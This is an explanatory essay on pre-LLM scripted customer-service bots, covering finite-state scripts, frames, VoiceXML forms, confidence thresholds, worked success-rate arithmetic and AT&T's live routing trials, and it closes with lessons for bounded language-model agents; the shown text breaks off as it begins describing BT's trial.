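# Scripted customer-service bots before large language models, and what they teach about deploying automated agents

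## What scripted customer-service bots were and how they spread

A scripted customer-service bot is a program that answers a company's customers by following steps and wording that people wrote in advance. A caller who presses 2 for billing is using one, and so is a shopper who clicks "Order status" in a chat window and gets a tracking link. These bots came into use on telephone lines in the 1970s, on websites around the turn of the century and in messaging apps in 2016. Companies had no other practical way to automate conversations with customers until after 2022, when large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and compose their own replies, became an alternative. Many contact centres still use scripted bots, according to TechTarget's *The evolution of chatbots and generative AI*.

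In *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) distinguish programs that imitate open-ended chat from programs that carry out a fixed task. ELIZA, the 1966 imitation of a psychotherapist, is a chat program. A customer-service bot has a task, such as tracing a parcel or taking a payment, and needs very little small talk to do it.

### The parts of a script

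Suppose a customer types "my parcel hasn't come" to an online shop's bot. The program compares the message with a fixed list of reasons for contact, such as order status, returns and lost passwords, and picks the closest match. Each reason on the list is called an *intent*. To look up the order, the program needs an order number. This required piece of information is called a *slot*, and the program fills it by asking a question that someone at the shop wrote in advance. *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) traces this form-filling design to GUS, a travel-planning program of 1977, and calls it the dominant industrial pattern for more than thirty years after that. Early commercial systems asked questions until every slot was full, queried the database, and reported the result in a template sentence.

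A carefully written script asks for a *confirmation* before canceling an order ("You want to cancel order 4417. Is that right?"). When the program can't match a message to anything on its list, it gives a *fallback*, typically an apology and a row of buttons. Some paths end in a *handoff*, where the program transfers the conversation to an employee, as when a phone company's customer disputes a roaming charge.

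Many scripts are *decision trees*, in which each answer leads to one of a fixed set of next questions or outcomes. On a phone company's fault-reporting line, the question "Is the light on your router green?" has one branch for yes and one for no, and neither covers a caller who answers "it was this morning."

Companies mostly judged these systems by their *automation rate*, also called containment or deflection, which is the share of contacts that end without a human employee. If a hundred people contact a phone company about their bills and sixty never reach a clerk, the rate is 60%. The automation rate doesn't measure *resolution*, which means that the customer no longer has the problem. Someone who hangs up halfway through the menu raises the automation rate but still has the wrong bill. One rough check on resolution is *repeat contact*, the same customer coming back within a set time.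 *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026), a paper on support for a bank's refer-a-friend programme, defines automation as the share of conversations closed without an operator and tracks repeat contact separately, because a closed conversation may not have solved the customer's problem.

The last term, *bounded deployment*, means putting an automated agent to work with limits on its subjects, actions or permitted statements, and with a route to a person. A phone company might let a bot read out a balance and take a payment but send every cancellation to staff. Scripted bots had limits whether or not anyone planned them, because a program with a fixed list of replies can't help with any other subject. Companies had to choose to provide a route to a person, and some left it out or hid it.

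### Keypads and speech on the telephone, 1970s to 2000s

Keypad menus depended on the push-button phone, which the Bell company introduced on 18 November 1963, according to Volmar's *Productive Sounds*, a history that draws on AT&T's archives. Each key sent a pair of audible tones that equipment anywhere on the network could decode, so the handset doubled as a slow data terminal. AT&T's toll-free numbers followed in 1967 and brought an unprecedented rise in calls to customer service. In the 1970s equipment makers combined push-button phones and toll-free numbers in interactive voice response (IVR), a telephone system that plays recorded prompts and takes key presses, or later speech, as answers. Employees took over at set points or where the system reached its limits. IVR could not come into wide use until the 1980s, when push-button phones reached a considerable share of households.

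Companies bought IVR to save wages and to stay open longer. Pieraccini and Lubensky (2005), two IBM researchers, estimated in their history *Spoken Language Communication with Machines* that labour made up over 70% of a typical call centre's running cost, so automating even a modest share of calls was worthwhile. According to *CALL CENTER TECHNOLOGY*, a TMCnet trade article, keypad systems only routed calls in the early 1990s, then answered simple questions (opening hours, the nearest cash machine), then read out account balances and recent transactions. After that, many companies tried to put every kind of transaction into the menu in the hope of cutting staff, and ended up with applications far too complicated for a twelve-key keypad. In a questionnaire study, *What's wrong with IVR self‐service* (2008), respondents strongly preferred an operator to a menu, which they thought took longer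 and allowed less individual treatment.

Speech recognition got round the keypad's main limit, which was that callers couldn't easily enter something like the name of a city. AT&T had already shown how much money simple speech recognition could save, with a 1992 system that sorted operator calls by listening for five phrases. The wider commercial market began in the mid-1990s with two start-ups, SpeechWorks, from MIT, and Nuance, from the Stanford Research Institute. While university and government-funded researchers worked towards free conversation with machines, the start-ups chose tasks simple enough for the recognisers of the day, such as reading out a parcel's tracking number, and wrote prompts that steered callers towards a small set of possible answers. In this approach, which specialists call directed dialogue, the system asks questions and the caller can only answer them. Early buyers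 included UPS, FedEx, two airlines and two stockbrokers.

Pieraccini and Lubensky, who both worked in the industry, say companies lost little by giving up free conversation, because callers wanted to finish the transaction quickly and hardly cared whether they could speak as they would to a person. Their judgement concerns short errands like checking a flight. Giving up free conversation also created a new profession, the voice interface designer, who wrote the exact wording of each prompt and the "call flow", a complete map of which step could follow which. VoiceXML, a shared programming language for such systems, became a web standard in 2000, with a second version in 2004.

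Analysts in the late 1990s forecast a market of several billion dollars for speech systems, but adoption was slower than expected. Pieraccini and Lubensky estimated that only about 5% of US interactive voice response (IVR) lines accepted speech in 2005. They also concede that the savings were easy to predict where a call centre had no automation, but much less obvious where speech replaced a working keypad menu.

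Large companies' phone menus had also grown so long that callers got lost in them. The remedy was open-prompt call routing, in which the system asks "How may I help you?", the caller answers freely, and a statistical model sorts the answer into one of a fixed number of classes, each tied to a department or a further menu. AT&T developed the method and others copied it. Speech Technology's *Nuance Installs NLP System for Nordic Telco* describes how the Norwegian phone company Telenor replaced its directed menus with a system of this type from Nuance, which reported a routing success rate of 80%. Callers could speak freely only in answer to the opening question. To train a model for that question, developers had to collect thousands of real answers and label each with what the caller wanted, and a consultant the magazine interviewed did not expect anyone to repeat that work for later questions.

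### Web assistants and messaging bots, 1998 to 2022

On the web, companies adopted bots to reduce the cost of calls and to handle sudden peaks in demand. eWeek's *Service Bots are Hot* (2001) describes a support manager at Logitech, a maker of computer accessories, who was about to launch a $49 web camera and feared that calls and e-mails would swamp the help desk. Logitech took on "Lily", a chat assistant from the supplier noHold, which loaded the company's manuals and lists of common questions into a database in about a month. According to the article, a call to a trained employee cost $20 or more by some estimates, while an automated answer cost 25 to 50 cents. Companies also wanted to answer customers outside opening hours. Rockford, a maker of car audio equipment, had installed automatic e-mail replies in 1998; half or more of its calls used to come in at weekends, when customers had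 to wait.

According to the same article, suppliers claimed that their bots resolved 70% to 80% of enquiries, but Mitchell Nitzan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, was seeing closer to 50% and advised buyers to check every reference. Over the following years, other large retailers adopted named assistants, such as IKEA's Anna.

Messaging bots spread quickly from 2016. On 12 April that year, Facebook opened its Messenger app to outside developers. The company's announcement, *How To Build Bots for Messenger* (Rosenberg, 2016), offered businesses access to more than 900 million people a month and suggested simple uses such as confirming a hotel reservation or sending a receipt. Bots appealed to businesses for their reach as well as their cost, since customers who already had the app needed nothing new. Microsoft, IBM and the Japanese messaging company LINE launched bot-building tools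 within months of one another. By the end of 2017, according to *ChatGPT and Chat History* (Grudin, 2023), the platform companies were reporting about a million bots worldwide, and Gartner was predicting that chatbots would power 85% of customer-service interactions by 2022.

Enthusiasm for bots faded in January 2018, when Facebook closed M, the Messenger assistant whose announcement in 2015 had set off the rush to build them. Employees had been finishing M's tasks when a request wasn't routine. Facebook had hoped to study these exceptions and automate them, but there were too many. Grudin, who worked on bots in these years and acknowledges that his own team's bot failed, thinks task-focused bots often need people to support them. This was unwelcome news to firms that had bought a bot to replace low-paid staff and now had to keep highly paid engineers to maintain it.

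Companies kept using bots anyway, and the tools for building them came to work in much the same way. Volmar lists Amazon's Lex, Google's Dialogflow, Facebook's Wit.ai, IBM's Watson and Microsoft's LUIS. A developer typically named the intents, supplied sample sentences for each, and wrote the replies. According to *Large-Scale AI in Telecom* (2025), a survey of the field, mobile operators adopted chatbots to shorten waiting times, lower support costs, offer service at all hours and collect data from the conversations. Language models removed the fixed list of intents. *Do Large Language Models Need Intent?* (2025) contrasts the older chain of separate modules, which relied on set categories such as "Billing Issue", with models that infer what the customer needs from the conversation and write the answer directly. The paper acknowledges that the categories had given companies clarity and control.

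### Trained understanding, hand-written flow

Some of these systems only looked for keywords, and a few lines of hand-written patterns can catch "where is my order" and its most common variants. But most systems of the kind that Jurafsky and Martin describe learned to recognise intents and slots from sentences that people had labelled, and commercial systems often mixed learned and hand-written parts. Telenor's router was a trained model with menus behind it. People often call all these systems "rule-based", which leads readers to imagine that they only looked for keywords.

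A bot is scripted if people decided the order of its steps and the wording of its replies in advance, even if it uses a trained classifier. The bank bot that Stoianov and colleagues set out to replace is an example. It used trained intent classifiers and hand-written text patterns to choose among the branches of a dialogue tree, and the chosen branch then fetched the customer's records or returned a prewritten answer. The team next tried a version in which a large language model did the classifying while the paths stayed fixed. This bot was better at recognizing what customers wanted, but it was still scripted. Either kind of classifier can send a customer down the wrong branch, but it cannot add new replies.

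### The question for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a large language model that converses with customers and can call tools, such as a lookup in customer records. It writes its own replies, so it can produce a *hallucination*, a statement that its sources do not support. Companies now deliberately limit what such agents can do. The agent that Stoianov and colleagues built to replace the bank's bot has seven tools, all read-only. It hands the conversation to an employee when the case needs powers it lacks, when the customer asks for a person, or when a dispute remains open. It answers hard questions itself if its sources allow.

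Some results from the scripted systems may not hold for a language-model agent. Customers still have the same errands, and managers still have the same wage bill and the same temptation to count a closed chat as a solved problem. But the people who wrote a script could read every template their bot would ever use before any customer saw it. Nobody can read everything a language model might say in advance, and much of what made scripted bots safe to deploy may have depended on that check.

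The evidence varies greatly in quality. Design documents record what a system could and could not do. Trials on live telephone calls measure how often callers completed what they called to do. Company records measure the same thing on a far larger scale, but companies choose what to publish. Transcripts and experiments show how people behaved towards a bot, and surveys show how they felt about it. Court cases establish who is liable when an automated answer is wrong. The comparison with language models draws on field tests that send some customers to the scripted bot and others to a language-model agent, and on benchmarks with simulated customers.

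## How the scripts worked and what their design guaranteed

Design documents and textbooks describe how a scripted bot used a customer's answer to choose what to say next. Suppose a phone company's customer finds a $38 roaming charge on her March bill, although she spent the whole month at home, and calls the company's automated line to dispute it.

### The script as a set of states

The simplest script is a finite-state machine, which is a fixed list of points in the conversation, called states, with rules for moving from one to the next. According to Kruijff-Korbayová's lecture slides *Language Technology II* (2006), the state determines what the system says, and the user's reply determines the next state. A script for the disputed bill might have seven states.

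| State | What the line plays | What it accepts | Where it goes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "What is your account number?" | eight digits | 2 |
| 2 | "Which month's bill is this about?" | a month | 3 |
| 3 | "Is it about calls, data, roaming or equipment?" | one of the four | 4 |
| 4 | "How much is the charge?" | a sum of money | 5 |
| 5 | "You want to dispute a roaming charge of $38 on your March bill. Is that right?" | yes or no | 6 if yes, 2 if no |
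| 6 | "Your dispute is open. Your reference number is..." | nothing | end of call |
| 7 | "I'm putting you through to a colleague." | nothing | handoff |

If a state rejects three answers, the line moves to state 7. Every possible conversation on this line is a path through those seven rows. In one such conversation, the customer gives her account number, says "March", "roaming" and "thirty-eight dollars", answers yes to the check and gets a reference number.

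The program is always in exactly one state, so it is always clear which question an answer belongs to. In state 2 the speech recogniser only has to tell twelve months apart, which is much easier than transcribing any English sentence. Pieraccini and Huerta (2008), who worked at the speech company SpeechCycle and at IBM, write in *Where Do We Go from Here?* that callers hesitate and stumble less when they get a precise question. They think this kind of script works best when callers already know what information the task requires, as when someone ordering a pizza expects to give a size and toppings.

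The drawback is that the caller has to answer exactly the question just asked. *Dialogue and Conversational Agents*, a 2006 draft chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, warns that such a system ignores or misinterprets everything else. If a customer opens with "there's a $38 roaming charge on my March bill and I was at home", the line rejects the sentence because state 1 accepts only eight digits. It asks for the account number again, and then asks her which month she means. Most of these systems also accepted a few commands in every state, such as "help" and "start over". The chapter says such a system may be enough for entering a credit card number or a password, but probably not for booking a flight.

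To handle callers who answer several questions at once, a designer could add a separate state for each combination of facts the caller may already have given. Four facts make 2⁴ = 16 combinations and ten make 1,024. The chapter calls this a "vast explosion" in the number of states.

### Frames and slots

Frames avoid the explosion by dropping the fixed order. A frame is a form with slots, each with a type of value it can hold and usually a question to ask. An earlier draft of *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2021) reprints a conversation with GUS, the travel planner that Bobrow and colleagues built. GUS asks where the client wants to go, and he names San Diego and adds the date, May 28. Both slots are now full, so GUS asks about the departure time. The client instead says he must be in San Diego before 10 am, and GUS offers a flight that lands at 9.15.

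Slots accepted only values of the right type. In GUS, a date was itself a small frame with a month name, a day between 1 and 31 and a weekday from a list of seven, so it could not hold "May 40". Designers could also attach rules to slots. For example, once the client had named a destination, a rule could enter the same city in the frame for a hotel booking.

The frame for the disputed bill has slots for the account number, month, type of charge and amount. The customer's opening sentence fills three of them, so the program asks only for the account number. A rule on that slot could then fetch the March bill and check that it contains a $38 roaming charge. The program needs only four questions, one per slot, and can take the answers in any order, because it tracks which slots are empty and doesn't need a separate state for each combination of filled slots.

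A company that handles several kinds of request needs several frames, and the program must first identify the customer's intent to choose the right one. For example, a sentence about a bill may be a dispute, a payment or a request for a copy.

Frames gave customers more freedom in the order they provided information, but the program could still use only what fit its slots. The customer also said she was at home all month. The frame has no slot for that, so the program drops it, though a clerk would probably treat it as the main point of her complaint.

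### How a VoiceXML form picks the next question

W3C's *Voice Extensible Markup Language (VoiceXML) Version 2.0* (2004) put states and frames into one common language for telephone systems. W3C, the World Wide Web Consortium, sets technical standards for the web. Its document defines an application as a "conversational finite state machine" made of menus and forms. Within each form, a program repeats three steps:

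1. It goes down the form in the order in which the author wrote it and selects the first field that has no value yet.
2. It plays that field's prompt and waits for speech, key presses, or an event such as silence or a request for help.
3. It stores the answer, runs any checks the author attached to the field, and returns to the first step.

The program asks its questions in the order the fields appear on the page, skipping any field the caller has already filled. Script authors can override this order by naming the next field, or by emptying a field so that the program asks its question again. If the disputed-bill form accepts sentences that fill several fields, the customer's opening remark fills the month, the charge and the amount. The program then asks only for the account number before going on to the confirmation.

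One of W3C's own examples is close to this case. A form named "billing_adjustment" uses a reusable component to collect the account number and home telephone number, asks for the adjustment amount, and sends it to the company's server without reading anything back to the caller. If the recogniser mistook "fifteen" for "fifty", the account would be adjusted by the wrong sum. The example illustrates reusable components, so it may not reflect what the editors would have recommended for a real billing line.

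The document's credit card form has more checks. It accepts Visa, MasterCard, Amex and American Express, so a caller who answers "Discover" gets an apology and a shorter version of the question. It counts the digits of the card number, 15 for American Express and 16 for the others, and rejects a number of the wrong length. Then it reads back the card type, the number and the expiry date and asks whether they are correct. If the caller says no, the form empties every field and starts again by asking for the type of card.

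### From the customer's words to a branch

The tables and forms above work only after something has turned the customer's words into one of the accepted answers. On telephone lines the usual tool was a grammar, a written list of the phrases that count as an answer to a given question. The grammar for a question about cities needs both "Los Angeles" and "L.A.". *Predicting caller responses*, a design guide from the speech company Nuance, advises developers to start with the most plausible answers and rely on further prompts for the rest, because a smaller grammar is faster and more accurate.

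Text bots could look for keywords. ELIZA, the imitation psychotherapist of 1966, gave each keyword a rank and applied a rule for the highest-ranking one in the sentence. "I know everybody laughed at me" contains "I", with rank 0, and "everybody", with rank 5, so ELIZA asked who in particular the person was thinking of. If it found no keyword, it gave a reply like "Please go on". A phone company's bot could use the same method and rank "roaming" above "bill", but "Please go on" would be of little use to a customer who wants something done about the bill.

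A pattern is a keyword rule with more structure. Jurafsky and Martin give an alarm-clock pattern that matches "wake me up", "set an alarm" and "get me up". It would miss "I have to be awake at six". Such rules are usually right when they match, but they miss many ways of saying the same thing, and experts need a lot of time to write them. One research system had thousands of these rules. For the disputed bill, a pattern with "dispute", "overcharged" and "wrong charge" misses "why am I paying for roaming when I never left home?" A crude version also matches "I don't want to dispute it, I just need a copy." More careful rules can handle that, and Jurafsky and Martin note that hand-written rules may remain more precise than trained classifiers on negation.

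With trained intent classifiers, like the one in Telenor's router, customers didn't have to know the company's categories. Pieraccini and Huerta give the example of a computer help line that asks whether the problem concerns hardware, software or networking, a question most callers can't answer. With a classifier, the customer with the roaming charge doesn't have to choose between "billing", "roaming" and "complaints".

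Developers sometimes used an existing set of rules to label incoming sentences, then trained a classifier on the labeled sentences. With enough examples, the classifier often did better than the rules.

### Confidence, confirmation and re-prompting

Recognisers and classifiers return a score with each answer, usually called its confidence. For example, a classifier might give a customer's opening sentence 0.62 for "dispute a charge", 0.25 for "explain a charge" and small scores for everything else. The script compares the top score with a threshold the developer has chosen. In VoiceXML, scores run from 0 to 1 and the default threshold is 0.5. The program treats any speech that scores below the threshold as if it had matched nothing. Developers could set a stricter threshold for a whole application and a looser one for a single form.

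Jurafsky and Martin describe a finer scheme with three thresholds. If the score is below the lowest threshold, the program rejects the answer. Between the lowest and the middle, it asks an explicit confirmation question ("Do you want to dispute a charge?"). Between the middle and the highest, it confirms implicitly by building its understanding into the next question ("Which month's bill has the charge you want to dispute?"). Above the highest, it continues without confirming. With thresholds of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, a score of 0.62 leads to the explicit question.

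Explicit confirmation makes mistakes easier to correct, since the customer only has to say no, but it also makes the call longer and more stilted. Developers often based the choice on how serious a mistake would be, and asked for explicit confirmation before booking a flight or moving money, even when the confidence score was high.

Raising the confidence threshold sent fewer customers down the wrong branch, but more of them heard an apology for a sentence that the program had classified correctly. Pieraccini and Huerta wrote in 2008 that speech recognisers' confidence scores were still highly unreliable, especially for parts of a sentence.

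After rejecting an answer, the program has to ask again. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from a handbook on voice interfaces by Cohen and colleagues (2004). Asked when he wants to leave, a caller says he needs to be in New York in time for the first World Series game. The system apologises and asks for the month and day, and he says October fifteenth. If it had just repeated the question, he might well have given the same answer. But the experiments that Cohen and colleagues summarise found that after a first failure, people much preferred a quick "I'm sorry?" or "What was that?", with more detailed guidance only if that failed too.

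Most scripts set a limit on these attempts. In one of W3C's examples, a component that collects a Social Security number stops after the third mismatch and returns control to the form that called it. The form's author decides what happens next, and the standard doesn't require sending the caller to an employee. When an application exits, the platform may play a main menu, transfer the caller or drop the call. BT, the British phone company, explicitly designed its system to fail safely, but each company decided this for itself.

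### The arithmetic of four questions

If the program understands each answer 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it understands all four answers the dispute needs in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 66% of calls. It misunderstands at least one answer in about a third of calls, even though it performs well on each question.

Now suppose the program catches every mistake and asks once more, again with a 90% chance of success. An answer fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so all four answers are right in 0.99⁴ ≈ 96% of calls. Confirmation and re-prompting therefore make the service far better with the same recogniser and a few extra lines of script.

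The 96% figure assumes that the program catches every mistake and that the second attempt is independent of the first. The program catches a mistake only if the score is low or the customer notices the error when the program reads the answer back. In W3C's sample dialogue for the credit card form, the caller keys in fifteen digits, the program reads back sixteen, and the caller confirms them. The mismatch is presumably an editing mistake in the standard, but real callers may also confirm a long number that is wrong.

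Second attempts aren't independent of first ones either, because people repeating themselves to a machine tend to speak louder and longer, as in "I said BAL-TI-MORE, not Boston", and recognisers handle this badly. In an early system called TOOT, according to research cited by Jurafsky and Martin, the word error rate on corrections was double the rate on other speech. If the chance of misunderstanding an answer also doubles, a retry succeeds 80% of the time instead of 90%.

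| Assumption | Each answer right | All four right |
|---|---|---|
| No retry | 90% | 66% |
| Every mistake caught, retry succeeds 90% of the time | 99% | 96% |
| Every mistake caught, retry succeeds 80% of the time | 98% | 92% |
| Half of mistakes caught, retry succeeds 80% of the time | 94% | 78% |

Catching mistakes matters more than the quality of the retry. Halving the share of mistakes caught leads to a 14-point drop, while the harder retry leads to a 4-point drop.

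The timing of the check also matters. The credit card form asks for confirmation once, at the end, and clears everything if the caller says no. If the disputed bill's four questions were handled this way, with every mistake caught and a second full pass as likely to succeed as the first, 1 − 0.34² = 88% of calls would succeed, compared with 96% when the program repairs each answer on the spot. Callers would also answer an average of 1.4 extra questions instead of 0.4. But repairing answers on the spot may require a confirmation after every question, so a designer with a good recogniser could reasonably prefer the single check.

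All these figures also depend on every caller having the same 90% chance of being understood, but some have a strong accent or a bad line. Suppose the program understands four callers in five 97.5% of the time and the fifth only 60% of the time, which still averages 90%. If it catches every mistake and allows one independent retry, nearly all of the first group get through, but only half of the second do (0.84⁴ ≈ 50%). The overall rate is 90%, but nearly all the failures fall on the same fifth of customers.

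### Requests with no branch

All of this assumes the customer's answer is on the list. Suppose she refuses to pay the $38, the company adds a late fee to her April bill, and she calls again. When the line asks which charge she means, she says, "It's the roaming, and the late fee you added because I wouldn't pay the roaming." The script has no branch for two charges, let alone two on different months' bills where one depends on the other.

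With a strict grammar, the caller's sentence matches nothing. The system plays an apology, lists the four options, and transfers her to a person after the third failure. This is tedious, but the logs record the failure and she reaches someone who can help.

A script that looks for keywords does worse, because it finds "roaming", fills the slot and drops the late fee. At the end it asks whether she wants to dispute a roaming charge of $38 on her March bill. Those details are correct, so she may well say yes. The question can't reveal the missing late fee because it covers only what went into the slots. She gets a reference number, the company counts the call as automated, and the late fee stays on her account.

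Some requests fall outside the intent list. For example, a caller might say that the company's mast behind his house hums at night. A typical classifier of the kind Jurafsky and Martin describe divides a total score of 1 among its categories, so one of them always scores highest. Here "report a fault" may score well above the rest, because people who report faults also talk about masts.

Developers had a few ways to detect such requests. A grammar rejects any phrase that isn't in it. A classifier with a threshold rejects sentences that score below it in every category, which catches vague requests but misses the humming mast if "report a fault" scores 0.8. Developers could also train an extra "none of these" category on irrelevant requests, though the classifier would mostly learn to recognize the kinds they had already seen. Employees could read the failed conversations afterwards to learn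 what the company should add, though this didn't help those customers.

The bot then usually resorted to some form of fallback. In *Why virtual assistants fail and how to avoid it*, an article for IBM, which sells tools for building such assistants, Rodríguez and Zubieta Angulo criticize bots that give up at a low score with "I'm not yet trained for this question". They recommend searching the company's documents for something close to what the customer asked. This widens the range of answers, but nobody has checked in advance that a given passage fits a given question.

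Re-prompting doesn't help when the script doesn't cover what the caller wants. The prompts that Nuance recommends after an unrecognised answer explain more clearly how to reply, which helps when callers want something on the list but have put it in the wrong words. A caller with a humming mast can hear the options three times without finding one that applies. If one caller in ten is in this position, the 96% in the table applies only to the other nine, and the success rate over all calls falls to 86%.

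### Branches and upkeep

How much work it takes to add a missing branch depends on whether later steps depend on earlier answers. If every question has four answers and each answer leads to its own follow-up question, two questions make 16 branches, three make 64 and five make 1,024. The script for the disputed bill avoids this growth because the next question is the same whichever month the customer gives, and the same is true for the type of charge. Adding another question of that sort adds one state.

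Company rules tend to undo this saving. Suppose business and private customers have different rights, each of the four types of charge has its own refund policy, and the company treats bills more than 60 days old differently from recent ones. There are 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 outcomes, each of which needs its own wording and test. One more yes-or-no question, such as whether the customer has already paid, doubles the number to 32 if the answer matters in every case. A change to the 60-day rule affects every outcome.

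Each question also needs its own supporting text. The commercial specifications that Pieraccini and Huerta describe included a call flow and tables listing each state's prompts, the kinds of answer it accepted and the conditions for moving on. One question may need a first prompt, two re-prompts, a help message and a message for silence. Five such questions need 25 pieces of text, but a customer who answers each one on the first try hears only five. VoiceXML saved authors some work by letting them write a component once, such as one that collects an account number, and use it in several services.

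Even a small change requires edits in many places. If the phone company starts charging for satellite messages, somebody must add the new charge to the question in state 3, the grammar behind it, the re-prompts, the help message, the classifier's training sentences and the program that files the dispute. If they forget the grammar, the line offers customers an option and then fails to recognise it when they say it.

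Adding intents also causes problems, because each new one can take sentences away from any of the old ones. Twenty intents make 190 pairs that a classifier might confuse, and the twenty-first adds 20 more. Rodríguez and Zubieta Angulo advise companies to keep checking for overlap between requests and to hold back some sample sentences for testing. They also report that companies in their own projects commonly treated a bot as finished once it was built, when it needed continuous monitoring and new training. IBM has a commercial interest in long engagements, but their account fits Grudin's recollection of bots that needed highly paid engineers.

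### What the design guaranteed

Pieraccini and Huerta call the principle behind commercial practice "VUI-completeness" (VUI stands for voice user interface). The specification must cover every situation that can arise in a conversation, and each conversation must end either with the customer completing the task as specified or with a fallback such as a transfer to an operator. Research systems rarely met this standard, because they allowed callers to say too many things for anyone to list. Commercial developers needed a complete list because the paying client had to sign it off.

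The first benefit to the client was that it could check the bot's wording in advance, which it can't do when a language model writes the replies, even within a written flow. There were two small exceptions. The values inserted into a template, such as "$38", came from the customer's words or company records, so an approved template could still state a wrong balance. And if an author neglected to write a message for an unrecognised answer, VoiceXML platforms played a default message worded by the platform's supplier.

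The client could also review the paths through a script. The script for the disputed bill allows three attempts at each of its first four questions, so a caller can reach the confirmation in 3⁴ = 81 ways, even if the caller never answers no to it. All 81 pass through the same few states, so a reviewer can cover them by checking each state and every exit from it. When a call goes wrong, an engineer can use the logged sequence of states to find the row of the table that sent the caller the wrong way.

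The same sequence of recognised answers always produced the same replies, provided the records behind them hadn't changed. Two customers with the same complaint could still get different treatment if the recogniser made an error with one of them. But the company could be sure that no caller would persuade the system to invent a refund policy.

None of this ensured that customers ended up in the right place. The specification describes what happens after the program has classified a sentence, but not how often the classification is correct, which developers could find out only by testing on real speech. A specification could also be complete without including a way out that customers could find. In VoiceXML 2.0, for example, the platform's universal commands, such as "help" and "cancel", are off unless the author turns them on.

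The design also couldn't guarantee that a script stayed accurate. If the phone company shortens the time limit for disputes from 60 days to 30 and nobody edits the lawyer-approved prompt, every caller will still hear 60 days.

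## Trials on live telephone calls

Between the late 1990s and 2000, AT&T and BT connected experimental systems to working customer lines to measure how often real callers reached the right place. Both systems used open-prompt routing, which let callers state their requests in their own words. The callers were customers ringing about a faulty line or a misdialled number, and they had not volunteered for a trial.

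### AT&T's "How May I Help You?"

AT&T's operators placed collect and card calls, gave out area codes and credited people for wrong numbers. Gorin (1997), in the talk *How May I Help You?*, described the aim as a machine that acts on "what people actually say" without requiring callers to use the designer's words. To build it, Riccardi, Gorin and colleagues started from 10,000 recorded conversations with human operators (*A Spoken Language System for Automated Call Routing*). They labelled each caller's first reply with one of 14 call types or "other". The replies averaged 19 words, and the speech recogniser got only about half the words right.

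The system could tolerate this because certain phrases were strong evidence of one call type. *Processing of Semantic Information in Fluently Spoken Language* (Gorin, 1996) reports that callers who said "long distance" wanted a credit only 55% of the time, but those who said "made a long distance" wanted one 93% of the time. Callers who said "wrong" wanted a credit 92% of the time, but only 48% of credit requests contained the word. With added phrases built around words such as "dialed" and "disconnected", the program could find 64% of credit requests and be right 95% of the time. It still missed a caller who had misread their wife's handwriting, and it wrongly matched one who said "i don't know if it's a wrong number".

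Gorin points out that these two errors have different consequences. A missed request goes to an operator, so the company only loses a chance to automate the call, while a false match sends the caller to the wrong place. Boyce (2000), in *Natural Spoken Dialogue Systems For Telephony Applications*, reports that the AT&T system could classify 97% of requests correctly even with 32% of the words wrong. Boyce doesn't give the share of requests that the system declined to classify, so readers can't use the 97% to calculate the share of callers served.

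AT&T then tested the system on live calls, because people who act out a scripted errand in a laboratory phrase their requests unnaturally. *Knowledge Collection for Natural Language Spoken Dialog Systems* (Ammicht, Gorin and Alonso, 1999) describes three trials. In each, a hidden human agent listened to the call and could override the system without the caller noticing. In the first trial, the agent ran almost the whole conversation after the opening prompts. By the second, the system could complete some requests by itself. The third collected 12,000 replies from thousands of customers in two weeks.

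The system completed the caller's task in 67% of the 4,692 live calls that Walker, Langkilde-Geary and colleagues (2011) analysed in *Automatically Training a Problematic Dialogue Predictor for a Spoken Dialogue System*. In the other 33%, the caller hung up, the hidden agent took over, or the system carried out the wrong task. One caller asked for a credit and explained that the call had gone to the wrong area code. The system then asked the caller to choose among three reasons. The caller, humming impatiently, said it was a wrong number and hung up at the next question. Another caller wanted to know the amount of a bill. The system took this as a request to charge a call to a different number, collected the numbers it needed and put a call through.

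On an unsupervised line, both of these calls would have raised the automation rate. The second would also have looked like a completed transaction in the system's log. Walker and colleagues could tell it had failed only because people had transcribed the calls and labelled what each caller wanted.

The 67% also needs careful interpretation. *Learning to Predict Problematic Situations in a Spoken Dialogue System* (Walker, Langkilde and colleagues, 2000), an earlier analysis of 4,774 calls, reports a completion rate of 64% and mentions calls that the system transferred to an operator as a separate outcome. The completed calls and the three kinds of failure add up to 100%, so the researchers presumably either left the transfers out or counted them as completed. Either way, the system handled less than 64% of all incoming calls by itself.

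The failures are also hard to interpret. A caller may hang up out of frustration or a general dislike of machines, or because a child has started crying. Some hidden agents probably took over calls that others would have let continue. Because an agent was always listening, the trials couldn't show how those calls would have ended without help.

Walker and colleagues also checked every exchange in the 4,692 calls. When the system received any input, it understood 63% of replies correctly. It still completed two-thirds of the calls because it could ask again. The researchers then trained a program to spot failing calls early enough to transfer them. Using only the first two exchanges, the program predicted the outcome correctly for about 80% of calls, compared with 67% for a rule that always predicts success. A wrong prediction would either transfer a caller who was doing fine or leave a struggling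 caller with the system.

### A harder job for the same method

AT&T next targeted customer care, where people ask about bills and calling plans. *Semantic Information Processing of Spoken Language*, by Gorin, Wright and colleagues, compared recordings of these calls with the operator calls.

| | Operator services | Customer care |
|---|---|---|
| Call types on the list | 15 | 19 |
| Average length of first reply | 19 words | 39 words |
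| Replies with more than one request | under 2% | 12% |
| Replies that fit no type on the list | 12% | 26% |

One customer-care reply in eight contained more than one request, such as disputing a roaming charge and a late fee together. The system still classified over 90% of replies correctly, but only when the researchers let it reject 30% of the requests it was designed to handle.

If 100 people call, the list covers 74 of their requests. The system accepts 52 of those and gets about 47 right, so fewer than half of the callers get past the first question correctly, even though the system is 90% accurate on the listed requests it accepts. It may also accept some of the 26 requests that aren't on the list, and any of those would go to the wrong place.

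These results came from recorded conversations with human agents, and the researchers expected people to speak more simply to a machine. AT&T then installed the system nationally for its long-distance customers, according to the abstract of Gorin's later talk, *Semantic information processing of spoken language*. The abstract mentions tests on live traffic from that service but gives no figures.

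### BT's two days in Leicester

BT's operator services handled over a billion calls a year and employed the equivalent of nearly 20,000 full-time operators, according to Edgington and Attwater's *Building and automatic receptionist*. People dialled 100 to report a bad line, book an alarm call or complain about coins lost in a payphone. Some had no sensible request, such as one recorded caller who laughed and said "this is satan".

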